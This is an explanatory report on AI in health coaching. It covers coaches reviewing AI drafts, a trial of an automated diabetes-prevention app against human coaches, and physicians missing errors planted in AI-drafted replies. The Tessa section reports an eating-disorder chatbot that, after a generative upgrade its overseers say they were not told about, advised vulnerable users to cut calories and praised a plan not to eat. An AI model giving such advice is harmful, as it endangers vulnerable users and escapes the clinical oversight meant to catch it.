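Eleven of the 20 counsellors interviewed by Pham and colleagues worried about losing skills or never developing them. One feared being unprepared for telephone calls, where there would be no draft. Review could suffer too, because a coach who has rarely written a plan unaided may be less able to notice when a drafted plan is wrong. Beginners may therefore be the least reliable people to check drafts, even though they may also benefit most from them. A programme could have new coaches write their own message before comparing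 it with the draft, but this would lose most of the time saved.

### Nutritionists and AI diet plans

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Med-Diet*, ran a small experiment on a subject closer to coaching. They built an LLM system that drafts diet plans for people with chronic diseases, using clinical guidelines for 17 diseases and a fixed template that requires safety precautions. Two registered nutritionists wrote plans for nine hospital patients on their own, and a week later revised the system's drafts for the same patients.

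The median time per plan fell from 17.5 to 13 minutes, including time spent reading the patient's records. Three clinical experts rated the assisted plans higher for accuracy, personalisation, practicality and overall recommendation. Safety and nutritional balance showed no reliable improvement.

The nutritionists had already solved each case once before they edited the drafts, which may explain part of the gain. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the drafts and how much from the editing. If a draft was better than what a nutritionist would have written alone, the final plan could score higher even if the nutritionist barely looked at the draft. Also rating the unedited drafts would show what the nutritionists added.

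### What an unedited draft can reveal

Poursoltan and colleagues warned that an unchanged draft may be a good one or one that nobody checked carefully. The record is the same whether the coach checked the draft and agreed with it, was in too much of a hurry to check, or had come to trust the software because the last fifty drafts were fine.

The share of drafts that coaches edit is no better a measure of how carefully they check. In an invented example, two coaches each receive 100 drafts, 10 of which contain an error.

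| | Coach A | Coach B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error corrected | 8 | 1 |
| Drafts edited only for style | 22 | 29 |
| Total drafts edited | 30 | 30 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 10% |

A manager who saw only the totals would think that the two were equally careful.

Light editing can also go with thorough checking, so a low rate of editing should not count as proof of carelessness. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked three physicians to review 24 AI-drafted reports on how well patients were following their treatment. The physicians changed only about 8% of the text, yet on average they reported saving no time compared with writing the reports themselves. Zhang and colleagues say the physicians felt obliged to verify everything because they remained responsible for it, and call this an "accountability paradox".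 The evidence is thin, because the three physicians rated the time saved instead of being timed, and more than half of the cases were urgent.

Jimison's coaches, by contrast, saved a third of their time. The physicians' reports took at least 15 minutes to write by hand. The coaches' messages were much shorter and contained less that could injure a patient. The coaches may also have checked less, but neither study recorded what the reviewers read, so it is impossible to tell from these studies.

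Logging how long each draft stays open would help a little to show whether coaches send drafts unchanged because they agree with them or because they are rushed or trust the software. A coach who sends a 150-word draft after two seconds has not read it, but a longer delay proves little because the coach may have been doing something else. Measuring the share of errors that coaches catch still requires independent experts or planted errors. Researchers have planted errors in drafts for physicians, who missed many of them.

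### Giving the coach part of the work

Another way to keep coaches attentive is to stop giving them finished messages. Pham and colleagues suggest that complete drafts may favour efficiency over engagement, and that software could offer a single phrase or a safety warning instead. Sibly, a coaching service that employers buy for their staff, already works somewhat like this. Its software detects the topic of a text conversation and "nudges" the coach with a next step, such as a screening questionnaire or a relevant benefit. In *AI-Enabled, Text-Based Health Coaching and Navigation for Employees to Support Health Outcomes*, Wilbourne, Mirch-Kretschmann and colleagues (2025) report a median response time of 132 seconds, so replies can still be quick under this arrangement. The study had no comparison group, and several of the researchers worked for the company, so the effect of the nudges remains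 unclear.

A trial at the University of Alabama at Birmingham divides the work by task. *Gamified Optimized Diabetes Management With Artificial Intelligence–Powered Rural Telehealth Intervention (GODART)* (Mehta, John and colleagues, 2025) describes a 24-week programme for adults with type 2 diabetes who do not use insulin. The programme uses ordinary telephones because many rural patients lack a smartphone or find apps difficult. In a daily automated call, participants say in their own words what they ate. Software transcribes the answer and looks up the foods in a nutrition database.

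Half of the 88 participants get a weekly call from a human coach. For the other half, the weekly coaching works as follows.

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Record food, activity, medication and blood sugar testing | Automated daily call |
| Flag high intake of carbohydrate or saturated fat, and the foods responsible | Software |
| Suggest changes to the diet | Human coach |
| Comment on activity, medication and blood sugar testing | Software |
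| Deliver the advice | Automated weekly call |

If a participant's breakfasts push carbohydrate above the range, the software lists the foods responsible, such as muffins and sweetened coffee, and the coach might suggest eggs on some days. The coach has to think of the suggestion and can't simply approve finished advice, but still depends on the software to recognize what the participant said and count the food correctly. Staff can check the recordings, but a coach who sees only "within range" has little reason to ask for one. The comments on medication go out without the coach writing or approving them.

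Mehta and colleagues call this second arrangement "automated" coaching, although a person writes the dietary advice. *Feasibility of a semiautomated, individualized coaching intervention for glycemic management* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls a Korean system "semiautomated", even though it left more of the advice to software. A rule-based program generated the messages, including suggested changes to insulin doses.

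The GODART paper is a protocol, a plan that researchers publish before their results. The team had finished collecting data by October 2025 but does not appear to have published the outcomes. A later paper, *Bridging the Digital Divide in Diabetes Care* (2026), reports the patient interviews that shaped the design. The trial records coaches' time, which should show whether dividing the work this way saves them any. Because it is a pilot, it is likely to miss differences in A1C much smaller than 0.9 percentage points. A human coach reviews the diet data in both halves of the trial, so similar results would suggest that an automated call can replace the conversation. They would not show whether software could replace the coach's judgement about food.

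## An automated diabetes prevention programme tested against human coaches

With the drafting software described above, a person usually decided what a client received. *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis, Lalani and Abusamaan, 2025) tested an app that coached people with no person acting on individual cases. The trial randomly assigned 368 adults with prediabetes and overweight or obesity to the app or to a programme led by human coaches. After a year, about 32% of each group had met the target for lowering their diabetes risk.

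This trial is the strongest evidence so far for fully automated coaching, but there are few others like it. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* (Ekwunife, Nauta and colleagues, 2026) included 11 studies from a search up to August 2026, and this was the only randomised trial among them.

### The Diabetes Prevention Program

The Diabetes Prevention Program began as a clinical trial that compared intensive lifestyle coaching, the drug metformin and a placebo in adults at high risk of diabetes. After three years, coaching had reduced new cases by 58% and metformin by 31%. After 21 years, the reductions were 24% and 17%, according to George Washington University's *Benefits of Lifestyle & Metformin Interventions in Reducing Type 2 Diabetes* (2025).

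The original coaches were unusually persistent. Shaywitz (2025), who met some of them during his medical training, describes in *The Outsized Significance of A New Study of AI in Diabetes Prevention* how they pestered, humoured and listened to their patients. He writes that later programmes have usually achieved about half the original effect.

Few people take part in the CDC's year-long programme, which is the version for everyday use. In the trial's protocol, *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention*, Abusamaan, Ballreich and colleagues (2024) counted 2,147 recognised programmes in the United States, one for every 45,000 adults with prediabetes. Only about 15% of rural counties had one. Estimates of the share of eligible adults who participate range from below 1% to 2.4%.

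### What the app did

The app, Sweetch, came with a Bluetooth scale and automatically collected data such as steps, sleep, location and calendar entries. Users could also enter meals, medication and any exercise the phone had missed.

The software grouped these data into clusters and predicted which recommendation would suit the user. It also looked for the obstacle to a healthier habit, using a theory that behaviour depends on capability, opportunity and motivation. If the 58-year-old man with prediabetes had a full calendar, for example, the software would classify his obstacle as a lack of opportunity. It then selected a notification that used a suitable technique, such as setting a goal or planning when to exercise.

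The software used reinforcement learning to adjust the later messages. It checked whether a notification led to action and learned which prompts, content and timing worked for each user. Users could turn notifications off but not change how often or when they arrived.

Sweetch used no generative AI and did not hold conversations. But as with CoachAI's adherence score, a suggested walk that the man took despite his sore knee would probably count as a success.

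The coaching was fully automated, but company staff tried up to five times to get each participant registered and helped with technical problems. The company also updated the app during the trial, for instance by adding software that recognised meals from photographs.

### Who took part and what counted as success

The researchers recruited participants through hospitals in Baltimore, Maryland, and Reading, Pennsylvania, between 2021 and 2023. The median age was 58, and 71% were women. The researchers referred 183 people to the app and 185 to one of four CDC-recognised programmes, where trained lifestyle coaches taught the standard year-long course to groups by video. After the referral, the researchers did not encourage anyone to start or continue.

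A successful participant had to keep their A1C below 6.5%, the threshold for diabetes, and meet at least one of three targets at 12 months:

- lose at least 5% of their body weight
- lose at least 4% and average at least 150 minutes of physical activity a week
- lower their A1C by at least 0.2 percentage points

The man in the example could succeed by losing 5 of his 100 kilograms, by losing 4 and exercising enough, or by lowering his A1C from 6.0% to 5.8%. Research staff measured weight and A1C, and participants wore an activity monitor for one week a month, so the results did not rely on the app's own data.

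| Result | App | Human-led programme | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met at least one target (main result) | 31.7% | 31.9% | −0.2 (lower limit −8.2) |
| Lost at least 5% of weight | 16.9% | 20.0% | −3.1 (lower limit −9.7) |
| Lost at least 4% and was active enough | 12.6% | 12.4% | +0.1 (lower limit −5.5) |
| Lowered A1C by at least 0.2 points* | 26.9% | 26.9% | 0.0 (lower limit −9.1) |
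| Started the programme | 93.4% | 82.7% | +10.7 (4.2 to 17.3) |
| Completed the programme | 63.9% | 50.3% | +13.7 (3.6 to 23.7) |

*Among the 130 people in each group whose A1C was in the prediabetes range at the start.

The abstract of Ekwunife and colleagues' review mistakenly gives the figures in the third row, 12.6% and 12.4%, as the trial's combined result.

### What "noninferior" means here

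A noninferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is worse than the comparison treatment by no more than a margin fixed in advance, which Mathioudakis and colleagues set at 15 percentage points. Finding no significant difference between two treatments does not show that they work equally well, since a small trial can easily miss a real difference.

The app had 58 successes among 183 people and the human-led programmes had 59 among 185, a difference of −0.2 points. Chance could have moved this figure in either direction. Its standard error, which measures how much such a difference would typically vary between repeated trials, is

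√(0.317 × 0.683 / 183 + 0.319 × 0.681 / 185) ≈ 0.0486, or 4.86 points.

The lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is 1.645 standard errors below the observed difference:

−0.2 − (1.645 × 4.86) ≈ −8.2 points.

Because −8.2 is above −15, the app met the criterion for noninferiority.

The margin was generous, though. If 32% of people succeed with human coaches, an app that falls 15 points short would help only 17%, about half as many. By the same calculation, Sweetch would still have passed with 46 successes instead of 58.

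The protocol partly explains this. The researchers expected 30% to 40% of each group to succeed, but they assumed 50% when calculating the sample size because that rate requires the most participants. A 15-point margin is less than a third of 50% but nearly half of 32%.

The result was much better than the margin required, but it is still compatible with an app that helps 24 people in every 100 when coaches would help 32, or with one that does better than the coaches by a similar amount. In Consultant360's interview *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Coaching in Diabetes Prevention*, Mathioudakis acknowledged that the trial was too small to show that the programmes were equivalent, with neither much better than the other. He expected that a larger trial would show this.

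Noninferiority also matters only if the human-led programmes helped, and the trial had no untreated group to confirm that they did. Some participants might have met a target without a programme. *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care*, a review, reports that in an earlier trial of Alive-PD, another automated programme, people who received only usual care lowered their A1C by an average of 0.18 points in six months. That is close to the 0.2-point reduction that counted as success for Sweetch.

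*AI for Diabetes Prevention* (Mathioudakis, 2026), a set of lecture slides, defends the comparison group on the grounds that its results were similar to those of ordinary community programmes. This suggests that the coaches were typical, but it does not show how many of their clients would have succeeded without them.

### Starting and completing the programme

Participants began using Sweetch after about 11 days, compared with a median of 26 days for the human-led programmes, where they had to wait for a class to begin. The trial's rules might have narrowed this gap. The researchers held back the app for about a week to measure participants' usual activity, and they paused assignment whenever no class was due to start within 30 days.

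Shaywitz points out that the coaches did slightly better with the people who started. If all the successes were among starters, 39% of those who started the human-led programme succeeded (59 of 153), compared with 34% of those who started the app (58 of 171). This doesn't show that the coaches were better, because the people who started were not a random sample of each group. People willing to wait for a class and fit it into their week may have been more motivated than those who only had to install an app.

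The completion rates are harder to compare because the app programme's requirements took far less effort to meet. Under the protocol, participants completed the human-led programme if they attended at least eight sessions in the first six months and stayed involved for at least nine months. They completed the app programme if they used the app in at least eight separate weeks over the same six months and also stayed involved for at least nine months.

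### Safety checks outside the app

No clinician checked Sweetch's messages, but clinicians and researchers had already screened its users. They excluded people with unstable heart disease, dementia or an eating disorder, and people taking drugs for blood sugar or weight loss. They also excluded anyone whose primary care clinician thought a medical condition would hinder moderate exercise, which might have kept the man with the sore knee out of the trial.

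These exclusions limit how far the result applies to an app that anyone can download. Tessa, an automated chatbot for people with eating disorders, gave harmful diet advice to the kind of user this trial excluded.

Participants continued to see their own doctors, and research staff tested their A1C at 6 and 12 months. The protocol does not describe any way for the app itself to alert a clinician to a worrying case.

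The researchers considered the trial low-risk and expected no serious harm from the coaching. They planned to record adverse events mainly when participants reported them at study visits, and to grade them from 1 (mild) to 5 (death). The trial's abstract gives no adverse-event figures, and Ekwunife and colleagues did not collect harms as an outcome.

A group this small leaves considerable uncertainty about safety. Even if none of the 183 people suffered a serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about 1.6%, using the standard 95% limit.

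### The case for full automation

Supporters of automation mainly argue that it could reach people who get no coaching. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025), Benjamin Lalani, one of the researchers, says automated programmes are always available and less vulnerable to staff shortages. Mathioudakis told Consultant360 that a doctor could offer a patient such a programme the same day, without asking them to find a class that fits their schedule.

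Shaywitz adds that serving thousands more users should cost far less with software than with coaches, who each need training and support. Software also delivers its content more consistently. Its developers can compare two versions of a message and give everyone the better one, or copy a method that works well in one clinic and spread it to others.

On this view, the fair comparison for many people is between an app and nothing. The Sweetch trial did not test this, but the Alive-PD trial came closer by comparing an automated programme with usual care. *A Fully Automated Diabetes Prevention Program, Alive-PD* (Block, Azar and colleagues, 2015) describes the programme, which set weekly goals for each user and was delivered by email, web and phone. Over six months, its users lowered their A1C by an average of 0.26 points, compared with 0.18 for usual care, a real but small difference. They also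 lost more weight.

The evidence on cost is weaker. The Sweetch researchers planned to compare the costs and benefits of the two programmes over one year and a lifetime, using the company's figures for the app and Medicare's fees for the coaches. Johns Hopkins Medicine said in October 2025 that the cost analysis was still under way. Large savings seem likely if the app is cheap, but the trial has not yet shown them.

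### Criticisms and replies

The medical journal *JAMA* published the trial with an editorial by Leigh Perreault. ConscienHealth's *Can AI Replace Human Coaches for Diabetes Prevention?* (2025) summarises her main reservations. The trial's targets were substitutes for the outcome that matters, which is whether people develop diabetes. The participants were fairly motivated, comfortable with technology and came from only two sites.

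Perreault also noted that the human-led programmes had moved online because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers had anticipated this objection in their protocol, arguing that video classes remove the need to travel and so could improve attendance and make the coaches harder to match. They accepted that the findings apply better to remote classes than to in-person ones. According to Shaywitz, Perreault observed that participation was higher than is usual for in-person programmes.

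One physician who rated the trial for McMaster University's evidence service asked how either programme would compare with GLP-1 drugs, newer medicines for diabetes and weight loss, and expected the drugs to do appreciably better. Mathioudakis later replied that lifestyle programmes are more cost-effective and that better automation might narrow the gap, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *AI for Diabetes Prevention* (2026), a summary of one of his talks. The Sweetch trial cannot answer the physician's question because it excluded people taking these drugs.

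Shaywitz is otherwise enthusiastic but doubts that software will equal the best human coaches. The trial compared Sweetch with ordinary programmes, not with the unusually dedicated coaches of the original study.

Ekwunife and colleagues accept the finding of noninferiority but think that AI should supplement standard programmes instead of replacing them. They note that more people started and completed the app programme, but their clinical results were no better. Ten of the 11 studies in their review tested commercial products, and most had no comparison group. The Sweetch trial was more independent than many of the others because the US National Institutes of Health funded it and the company, although paid for its services, did not analyse the data or interpret the results.

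### Did users want a human coach?

Participants were less satisfied with the app than its results might suggest. EMJ's *AI-led Diabetes Prevention Programme Proves Unsatisfying for Patients* reports on a 2026 follow-up in which the human-led programme scored higher in every area of a 30-item questionnaire, with the largest gap in overall satisfaction. In the app group, 46.5% said they would have preferred a human coach, while 31.5% of the human-led group would have preferred the app.

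These figures don't isolate the value of a coach, because the human-led programme also included live discussion with other participants. They suggest that neither option suits everyone. Mathioudakis has proposed finding out which kind of programme fits each person before referring them.

Use of the app also declined during the year. *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* (Lalani, Siew and colleagues, 2026) analysed 151 people from the app group. Over 11 months, the median participant opened the app on 98 days. Older people used it more, with a median age of 65 among the heaviest users and 52 among the lightest. People with a higher body mass index used it less, although they were at greater risk.

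The heaviest users had 2.6 times the odds of success of the lightest users. Lalani and colleagues caution that using the app may not have caused the difference. More motivated people may have opened it more often, and people who were already losing weight may have enjoyed checking their progress.

### How much did the AI contribute?

The trial compared two packages. One combined AI notifications with a connected scale, activity tracking and lessons, and the other combined a coach with a curriculum and a group. Because the trial tested each package as a whole, it can't show which parts affected the results, or whether the AI had any effect.

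Lalani and colleagues asked 128 of the app's users which features had helped them reach their goals:

| Feature | Agreed that it helped |
|---|---|
| Digital scale | 50% |
| Weight tracking | 47% |
| Activity tracking | 45% |
| AI notifications | 29% |

Slightly more users disagreed that the notifications had helped (30.5%) than agreed. Users may not notice everything that influences them, and a notification can prompt a walk even if the user doesn't open the app. Still, Lalani and colleagues conclude that the contribution of AI personalisation is uncertain.

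Ekwunife and colleagues report a more direct test of personalisation in rural India. For six months, 1,048 adults received two WhatsApp messages a week, either personalised by AI or the same for everyone. The personalised messages did not improve body mass index or physical activity. The study did not assign people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but it does not support the idea that AI personalisation was responsible for Sweetch's results.

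Medical Xpress' *Tech alone can't replace human coaches in obesity treatment, study finds* (2024) reports on a separate noninferiority trial that tested the effect of a human coach. Both groups began with the same weight-loss tracking technology, but in one group it also sent participants' data to a coach, who advised them remotely. As the headline indicates, the technology alone was not an adequate substitute.

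The two trials don't necessarily conflict. Sweetch adapted its messages to each user and was compared with video classes, while the obesity trial added a coach who could see the participant's data. A coach may therefore improve on good tracking technology alone, even if an app can match a separate programme of classes.

In the obesity trial, participants who lost too little weight were randomly assigned to a modest or a more intensive addition to their treatment. Those who had started without a coach received supportive messages, either alone or with coaching. A service like Sweetch could similarly start everyone on the app and offer a coach to those who made little progress.

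### Medication, conversation and clinician review

The trial compared Sweetch with lay coaches, and no group had a physician, nurse or dietitian reviewing the app's messages. It therefore supports using software in place of a lay coach for screened adults, but it cannot show whether clinician review would have made the app safer or more effective. Testing that would require giving all participants the same app and randomly assigning some to have a clinician review its advice.

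Advice about medication is riskier and may face legal limits if unsupervised. Some automated dosing has nevertheless performed well. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, lists a trial by Nayak and colleagues (2023) of 32 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed to start or adjust insulin. Those who used an AI system reached their best dose in 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those under a clinician's usual care. Blood sugar came under control in 81% of the AI group and 25% of the other group. But with so few people, the trial could easily have missed a dangerous but uncommon error.

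The Sweetch result may not apply to LLM coaches either. Mathioudakis hopes LLMs could provide some of the trust and human connection that automated programmes lack, and his slides list an LLM-enabled "Sweetch 2.0" among future directions. A conversational version could answer the man's question about his sore knee, which the tested app was not built to do, but it could also give him a wrong answer. It would therefore need its own safety testing, including on questions about symptoms and medicines.

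## Tessa: an eating disorder chatbot that gave harmful diet advice

The Sweetch trial excluded people with eating disorders. In 2023, Tessa, a chatbot on the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) website, advised people with a history of these disorders to cut calories and lose weight. Tessa was a prevention programme, not a health coach, but like an automated coach, it talked to users about food and weight with no clinician checking its replies.

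### The scripted programme and its trial

Tessa grew out of Student Bodies, an online prevention programme that worked better when a human moderator encouraged the participants. Moderators were too expensive for a large population, so researchers at Stanford, Washington University in St. Louis and elsewhere adapted the material for a chatbot built by X2AI, a company later renamed Cass. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes Tessa's eight conversations, on subjects such as the thin ideal, healthy eating and bingeing. The programme was for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder. The researchers screened out women who seemed to have one already and told them where to find treatment.

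People wrote Tessa's replies in advance, and an algorithm chose among them by judging whether a user's message was positive, negative or unsure. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was therefore never truly rule-based, and Chan and colleagues themselves call it a hybrid. But a clinician could still read every reply before any user did, because the algorithm only chose from existing ones.

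Tessa's automatic praise was harmless by itself but could follow a harmful message. When Tessa asked for a small healthy eating goal, one user wrote "Don't eat", and the chatbot told the user to take a pat on the back. The researchers found such errors by reading transcripts every month for six months. Seven reviewers, who were mental health professionals and supervised students, split about 157,000 messages among themselves and spent at most 60 hours on them. They replaced most of the automatic praise with neutral wording. The new reply to "Don't eat" thanked the user for thinking about the question but still did not address the plan to stop eating.

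*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a randomised trial of the programme with 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. After six months, concern about weight and shape had fallen further in the chatbot group than in a waiting-list group, by a small margin of 0.19 standard deviations. The odds of remaining free of an eating disorder were 2.13 times as high with the chatbot (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). Overall symptoms improved more with the chatbot at three months but not at six, and it made no difference to depression, anxiety or belief in the thin ideal. Because the waiting-list group received nothing, some of the benefit may have come from getting any programme.

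### From launch to withdrawal

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022, and Cass ran it free of charge. According to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), NEDA offered Tessa to visitors at risk of an eating disorder but not to those it judged to have one.

NEDA also had a telephone and text helpline staffed by people. On 31 March 2023, its chief executive, Liz Thompson, told the volunteers by email that the helpline would close and that NEDA would "begin to pivot" to AI-assisted technology, naming Tessa. CBS News reported that the decision came after helpline employees voted to unionise. Former workers called the decision anti-union, while NEDA blamed legal liability and growing wait times, according to Fortune (2023). Thompson later said that NEDA had never meant Tessa to replace the helpline. One volunteer who tried the chatbot after the email told KFF Health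 News that it gave her links unrelated to her questions.

After news of the closure broke on 24 May, many people tried Tessa over the following holiday weekend. One was Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood. Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?* reports that she asked whether she could lose weight safely "without engaging my eating disorder". Tessa said she could. According to Maxwell's account in Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), it suggested losing 1 to 2 pounds a week, eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned, and staying under 2,000 calories a day.

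Alexis Conason, a psychologist who specialises in eating disorders, got similar advice. The Daily Beast reported that other users said Tessa recommended dieting even after they had disclosed an eating disorder. Maxwell sent NEDA her screenshots, and NEDA took Tessa offline less than 24 hours later, on 30 May. Maxwell and Conason were testing the chatbot, so their reports show what it would tell a vulnerable user but not how many such users it harmed.

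### Who knew about the generative feature?

NEDA at first described Tessa as a scripted program that had been attacked. Thompson told VentureBeat that "bad actors" had tried to trick the chatbot (*Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm*, 2023). She said in TheWrap that the arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming" (*Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*). She also quoted Michiel Rauws, Cass's chief executive, as saying the company was still working out how "a closed system" had produced the advice.

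In June, Rauws told reporters that Cass had added generative AI to Tessa in 2022 as part of an upgrade to how it answered questions. After that, Tessa could write replies that nobody had read beforehand. The parties still disagreed about who had known about the change.

| | NEDA | Cass | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Generative upgrade, 2022** | Cass never told NEDA, which would have refused | The contract covered it | They built Tessa to use only prewritten replies |
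| **Advice to choose "healthy" snacks, October 2022** | NEDA passed on the complaint | The text was prewritten, not generated | They did not write it |
| **Unsuitable reply, early 2023** | Thompson does not know which incident Cass means | The generative feature wrote it, NEDA reported it and Cass dealt with it | No comment reported |

The news reports don't quote the contract, so they don't settle the dispute. Both sides could be right if the contract allowed upgrades in general terms and nobody at NEDA realised what this upgrade did. If Rauws is right about early 2023, NEDA had seen a generated reply months before the scandal, perhaps without knowing that software had written it.

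Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist who helped lead Tessa's development, was no longer involved by then, according to The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023). In their press statements, neither NEDA nor Cass described any routine clinical review of transcripts after launch. Rauws said that Cass limited the AI to authoritative sources, attached disclaimers to its answers and fixed faults within an hour of users reporting them. The last safeguard depended on users recognising bad advice and reporting it.

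Thompson said that 5,200 people had used Tessa before the holiday weekend without complaints to NEDA. This seems to conflict with the snack complaint, which the head of another eating disorder charity had made and NEDA itself had passed on.

Cass later found about 25 unhealthy messages among the 25,000 exchanged that weekend, or 0.1%. This rate is a poor measure of the danger to someone who asked about dieting, because the 25,000 included every other kind of exchange. The share of people asking about weight who received harmful advice would be more useful, but neither organisation reported it.

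### Ordinary advice for the wrong person

Tessa's weight-loss figures were conventional. By a common rule of thumb, a pound of body fat stores about 3,500 calories, so a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories removes 1 to 2 pounds a week. The 58-year-old man with prediabetes, who wants to lose 5 to 7 kilograms, might get the same advice from his lifestyle coach.

A calorie deficit can worsen anorexia, since people with the illness may already be eating dangerously little. Counting calories and weighing oneself can also reinforce an obsession with weight in people who are not underweight. Maxwell said that following this kind of advice as a child had led to her eating disorder.

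A reviewer can check a reference to catch advice that is false for everyone, such as telling the man that an A1C of 6.0% is normal. But some advice is accurate in general and wrong for the person who receives it, and the reviewer has to know about that person to catch the error.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this knowledge changes safety ratings. The researchers had an LLM rate answers from three leading chatbots on a seven-point scale, with and without a profile of the user. For highly vulnerable users, the average rating fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the LLM saw the profile. In one case, a chatbot gave standard weight-loss advice to an invented 17-year-old who had recently regained weight after anorexia. It recommended a calorie deficit and weekly weighing, and mentioned disordered eating only in a warning at the end.

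The size of the drop is uncertain. The researchers did not check the LLM's ratings against clinicians' ratings, and their instructions allowed it to take off a point for vulnerable users. The chatbot in their example also had no information about the girl's anorexia, whereas Maxwell had mentioned her eating disorder in her question.

Some models give unsafe food advice even when users disclose an eating disorder. In *Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026), a clinician on the research team judged replies from three small, freely downloadable models. One of them, Qwen, gave unsafe replies to 1 of 23 ordinary food questions with no sign of risk, but to 21 of 23 requests in which the user mentioned an eating disorder or gave a misleading reason for asking. Another model, Gemma, refused all requests of the second kind in the clinician's sample.

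A filter for dangerous wording would have flagged little of Tessa's advice. The chatbot warned against losing weight too quickly and suggested seeing a professional, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot*. NEDA could have blocked all talk of calories and weight loss, since most people using its site were likely to be vulnerable. That would have stopped the advice to Maxwell, but not the praise for the user who planned not to eat. In a general coaching app, blocking those topics would withhold advice that the man with prediabetes needs.

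In *Safer for Whom?* (2026), Wang, Chu and colleagues, including Fitzsimmons-Craft, also reject blanket refusals, because such refusals deny people useful help and treat ordinary concerns as illness. They gave three newer models 97 questions from an online pro-anorexia community. High-risk replies were about twice as common when the models were given only the question as when they were also given a short description of the user. The models were also much less careful with users described as having a high body mass index, who can have eating disorders too. A reviewer who assumes that everyone with an eating disorder is thin could make the same mistake.

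### What clinician review would have caught

If a clinician had reviewed every reply before Tessa sent it, they would have seen Maxwell's mention of her eating disorder alongside a weight-loss plan. An eating disorder specialist would almost certainly have blocked the reply. A clinician without that training might not have, since Conason says less knowledgeable medical providers give patients the same harmful advice. A reviewer who saw only the reply, without Maxwell's question, would have had even less reason to object.

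This protection would have been slow and expensive. At the speed of the original transcript reviewers, just reading the weekend's 25,000 messages would have taken nearly ten hours. Users would have waited for replies that normally came within seconds, and NEDA would have had to pay for the human attention that the researchers had built Tessa to avoid.

Sampling would have cost less but could have missed the problem. If clinicians had read a random 5% of the weekend's messages, the chance of seeing at least one of the 25 unhealthy ones would have been

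1 − 0.95²⁵ ≈ 72%.

But bad messages tend to cluster. If all 25 came from five conversations, and the clinicians read 5% of whole conversations, the chance of their seeing at least one bad message would fall to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Either way, the users would already have read the advice.

Sampling could have been more useful in the months before. A single unfamiliar sentence, even a harmless one, would have shown a reviewer who knew the script that Tessa was no longer following it. Software could have checked every message against the script. This works only for a scripted chatbot. Clinicians at Grow Therapy, who check samples of AI coaching conversations, have no script to compare them with and must judge the advice itself.

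Clinical sign-off on the 2022 upgrade would probably have prevented the incident. Thompson said that NEDA would have refused the upgrade, and Fitzsimmons-Craft said that AI "isn't ready for this population". An unsure reviewer could have asked the chatbot a few questions about dieting, which was all Maxwell needed to expose the problem. The women in the trial had used a chatbot that could not write its own replies, so the trial's results no longer described the product on NEDA's website after the upgrade.

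Sign-off works only if the software company announces each change and someone with clinical knowledge has the power to refuse it. Cass believed it already had permission to change Tessa, so a contract would need to state which changes require fresh approval. These should include changes in who uses the service. The trial had excluded women with eating disorders, but closing the helpline was likely to send some of them to Tessa, even if nobody altered the software.

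Approving the script in advance would not have replaced transcript review. The researchers had approved the original script themselves and found its misplaced praise only by reading users' replies. A small change, a reminder added in January 2020, also left some users unable to stop the chatbot from messaging them. Chan and colleagues therefore recommended regular transcript review even for a finished programme. They published that advice in January 2022, a month before NEDA launched Tessa.

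### After Tessa

Thompson said Tessa would stay offline until NEDA and the researchers had revalidated all its content, and a spokesperson said it would return only in its rule-based form. Tessa does not appear to have come back.

The researchers are still working on scripted chatbots. WashU's *Eating disorder chat tool could improve access to care* (2025) announced a five-year, $3.7 million federal grant for one hosted by Wysa, a mental health company. Experts write its conversations, and it uses no generative AI "at this stage". The team plans to test it with about 800 people who have eating disorders and are not in treatment, a more vulnerable group than the women in the original trial. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Adolescent Chatbot (EMBody)* describes a separate trial, listed as enrolling, that will test a version of the prevention programme with 400 at-risk teenagers.

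## Do doctors catch errors planted in AI-drafted replies?

An unedited draft does not show whether anyone checked it. Biro and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2025 simulation, published in *npj Digital Medicine*, by using drafts with known errors. They asked 20 primary care physicians to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts.

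The physicians were answering medical messages rather than coaching, but their task was close to that of a coach who edits drafts. In both cases, a person describes a problem in everyday words, software proposes a reply, and a professional decides what to send.

### Four faulty drafts

The physicians worked at 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. They read messages of the kind that patients send through a portal, a clinic's secure messaging site, and could edit each draft before "sending" it to a fictitious patient. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors:

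- a misspelt medication name
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- failure to recognise diabetic ketoacidosis in a child, which the draft treated as a stomach bug

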